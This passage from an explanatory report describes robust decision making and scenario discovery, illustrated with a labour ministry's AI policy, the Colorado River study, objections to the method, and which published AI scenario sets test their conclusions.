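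With three scenarios and three policies, an official can do all this on one sheet of paper. But three scenarios may miss the combination of events that would ruin the plan. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, deals with this by testing a plan in thousands of futures before anyone writes a scenario.

The part that produces the scenarios is scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). For the labour ministry's Policy B, it would go like this:

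1. The team lists the uncertain factors and a plausible range for each. These might be the year in which AI can do month-long tasks, the share of employers that use it, and the share of displaced workers who find new jobs.
2. A computer picks several thousand combinations, spread across all the ranges.
3. A model estimates how Policy B would do in each combination.
4. The team decides what counts as failure, such as a net loss, and marks the futures in which it happens.
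5. An algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that most of the failures have in common.
6. The team describes those conditions as a scenario, changes the policy to do better there, and runs the test again.

The algorithm in the fifth step begins with a "box" that contains every future. It cuts a thin slice off one side, such as all the futures in which month-long tasks arrive after 2038, choosing the slice that most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures. It repeats this many times, shrinking the box around the failures.

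Two measures help the team decide when to stop. Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Suppose Policy B fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and one box contains 180 futures, 144 of them failures. Its coverage is 72% and its density is 80%. A smaller box would usually have a higher density but miss more of the failures. Bryant and Lempert also want boxes with few conditions, because people find a scenario with two conditions much easier to understand than one with nine.

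This reverses the usual order, because the team starts with the policy and uses its weaknesses to decide what the scenarios contain. The team can leave probabilities to the end and then ask only whether the dangerous box is likely enough to justify a different policy, much like asking whether a take-off is more likely than 22%.

It also shows which inputs are worth checking. Suppose the search finds that Policy B mostly fails when month-long tasks arrive before 2029 and most employers adopt AI. In the earlier calculation, these tasks arrived in April 2028 with four-month doublings and in September 2029 with seven-month ones, so whether the policy is likely to fail depends partly on the doubling time. The ministry would then have good reason to pay for better evidence on the rate of progress. If the policy failed only when such tasks arrived before 2027, none of the dates in the table would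 be early enough to matter, and the ministry could spend its money on something else.

### A test on the Colorado River

Water planners have used the method on real decisions. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western states, applied it with RAND's help in a study of the Colorado River. The Bureau finished the study in 2012 with the seven states that share the river's water. David Groves, Jordan Fischbach and colleagues describe the work in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013).

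They simulated the river and its reservoirs under thousands of combinations of future flow and demand up to 2060. One target was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Existing policies tended to miss this target when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which flow averaged less than 13 million.

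The first condition is close to the average flow of the past century, so the plan was vulnerable to futures that were not especially extreme. Planners could watch for both conditions by measuring the river. The team then tested packages of new measures, which made failures less common but did not prevent them all. Saving water in cities and on farms was worth starting early in most futures, while some of the more expensive projects could wait until conditions got worse.

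This is good evidence that public officials can use the method on a long-term decision with many interested parties. It is weaker evidence that they could do so for AI, because engineers understand how reservoirs fill and empty and could check their model against a century of river records. The study also doesn't show how the officials would have decided without the method.

### What critics can say

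The most serious objection is that nobody has a trusted model of what advanced AI would do to jobs, growth or security. Running a bad model thousands of times doesn't make its results more reliable, though it may make them look more scientific than a short written scenario about 2030. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the effects of automation on productivity and growth are uncertain and not always linear, and says that further modelling is under way.

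One reply is to use several simple models that disagree and treat the choice of model as another uncertain factor. If Policy B fails under all of them when AI advances quickly, that result is useful even if the ministry doesn't know which model is right. This works only if the models don't share a mistaken assumption. For example, if they all assumed that displaced workers keep spending at the same rate, none would show the fall in demand that cancels out most of the growth in Transformation Economy.

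The percentage of runs in which a policy fails also depends on the ranges the team chooses. If the team let AI become capable of month-long tasks at any time up to 2100 instead of 2040, a much smaller share of runs would fail, and the policy would look safer. The conditions under which it fails would be about the same, so officials should focus on those and ignore the percentage.

Another objection is that a full analysis needs programmers, subject experts and months of work, and AI may have changed by the time it is finished. That much effort could be reasonable for a national retraining system but far too much for a pilot scheme. The payoff table above, however, takes only an afternoon, and it may show that one policy does best under any sensible weights, in which case no further analysis is needed.

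Critics can also object that officials would be inventing the payoffs. In the example, changing B's result in a take-off from −3 to 1 would make B the choice under both equal weights and the regret rule. An official who wanted B from the start could easily find a reason for that change. Asking one team to propose the policies and another to score them would make this harder, as would publishing the scores.

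The defence of using a table is that officials who choose without one also make assumptions about how each policy would turn out, but nobody can see those assumptions. A table at least shows which guesses could change the decision. Here the ministry should ask its experts how a large retraining programme would do in a take-off. It needn't spend much time on how Policy A would do there, because even if A broke even, it would still lose with the scenarios weighted equally.

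### Which AI sets report such tests

Among the published sets, the OECD paper comes closest to testing its inputs, because it gives four arrival dates for its Progress Accelerates scenario. It recommends no policy, so it has no policy conclusion to test. METR, an outside group, ran the same kind of test on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model by changing one setting.

The Government Office for Science recommends stress tests but doesn't report which policies passed them. The Centre for Future Generations describes several rounds of feedback, including regular meetings with researchers from other organisations who criticised one another's scenarios. Such feedback can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether a policy would change if a scenario were left out.

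The comparison of ranking rules in the small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues comes closest to testing conclusions. The rules agreed, but they may not when others repeat the comparison.

Sarma and colleagues want organisations independent of AI companies to run open sensitivity analyses of influential forecasting models and compare the models' predictions with what happens. Publishers of scenarios could make that easier by printing the date, source and success rate of every starting figure, so that readers can replace it when METR publishes a new one.
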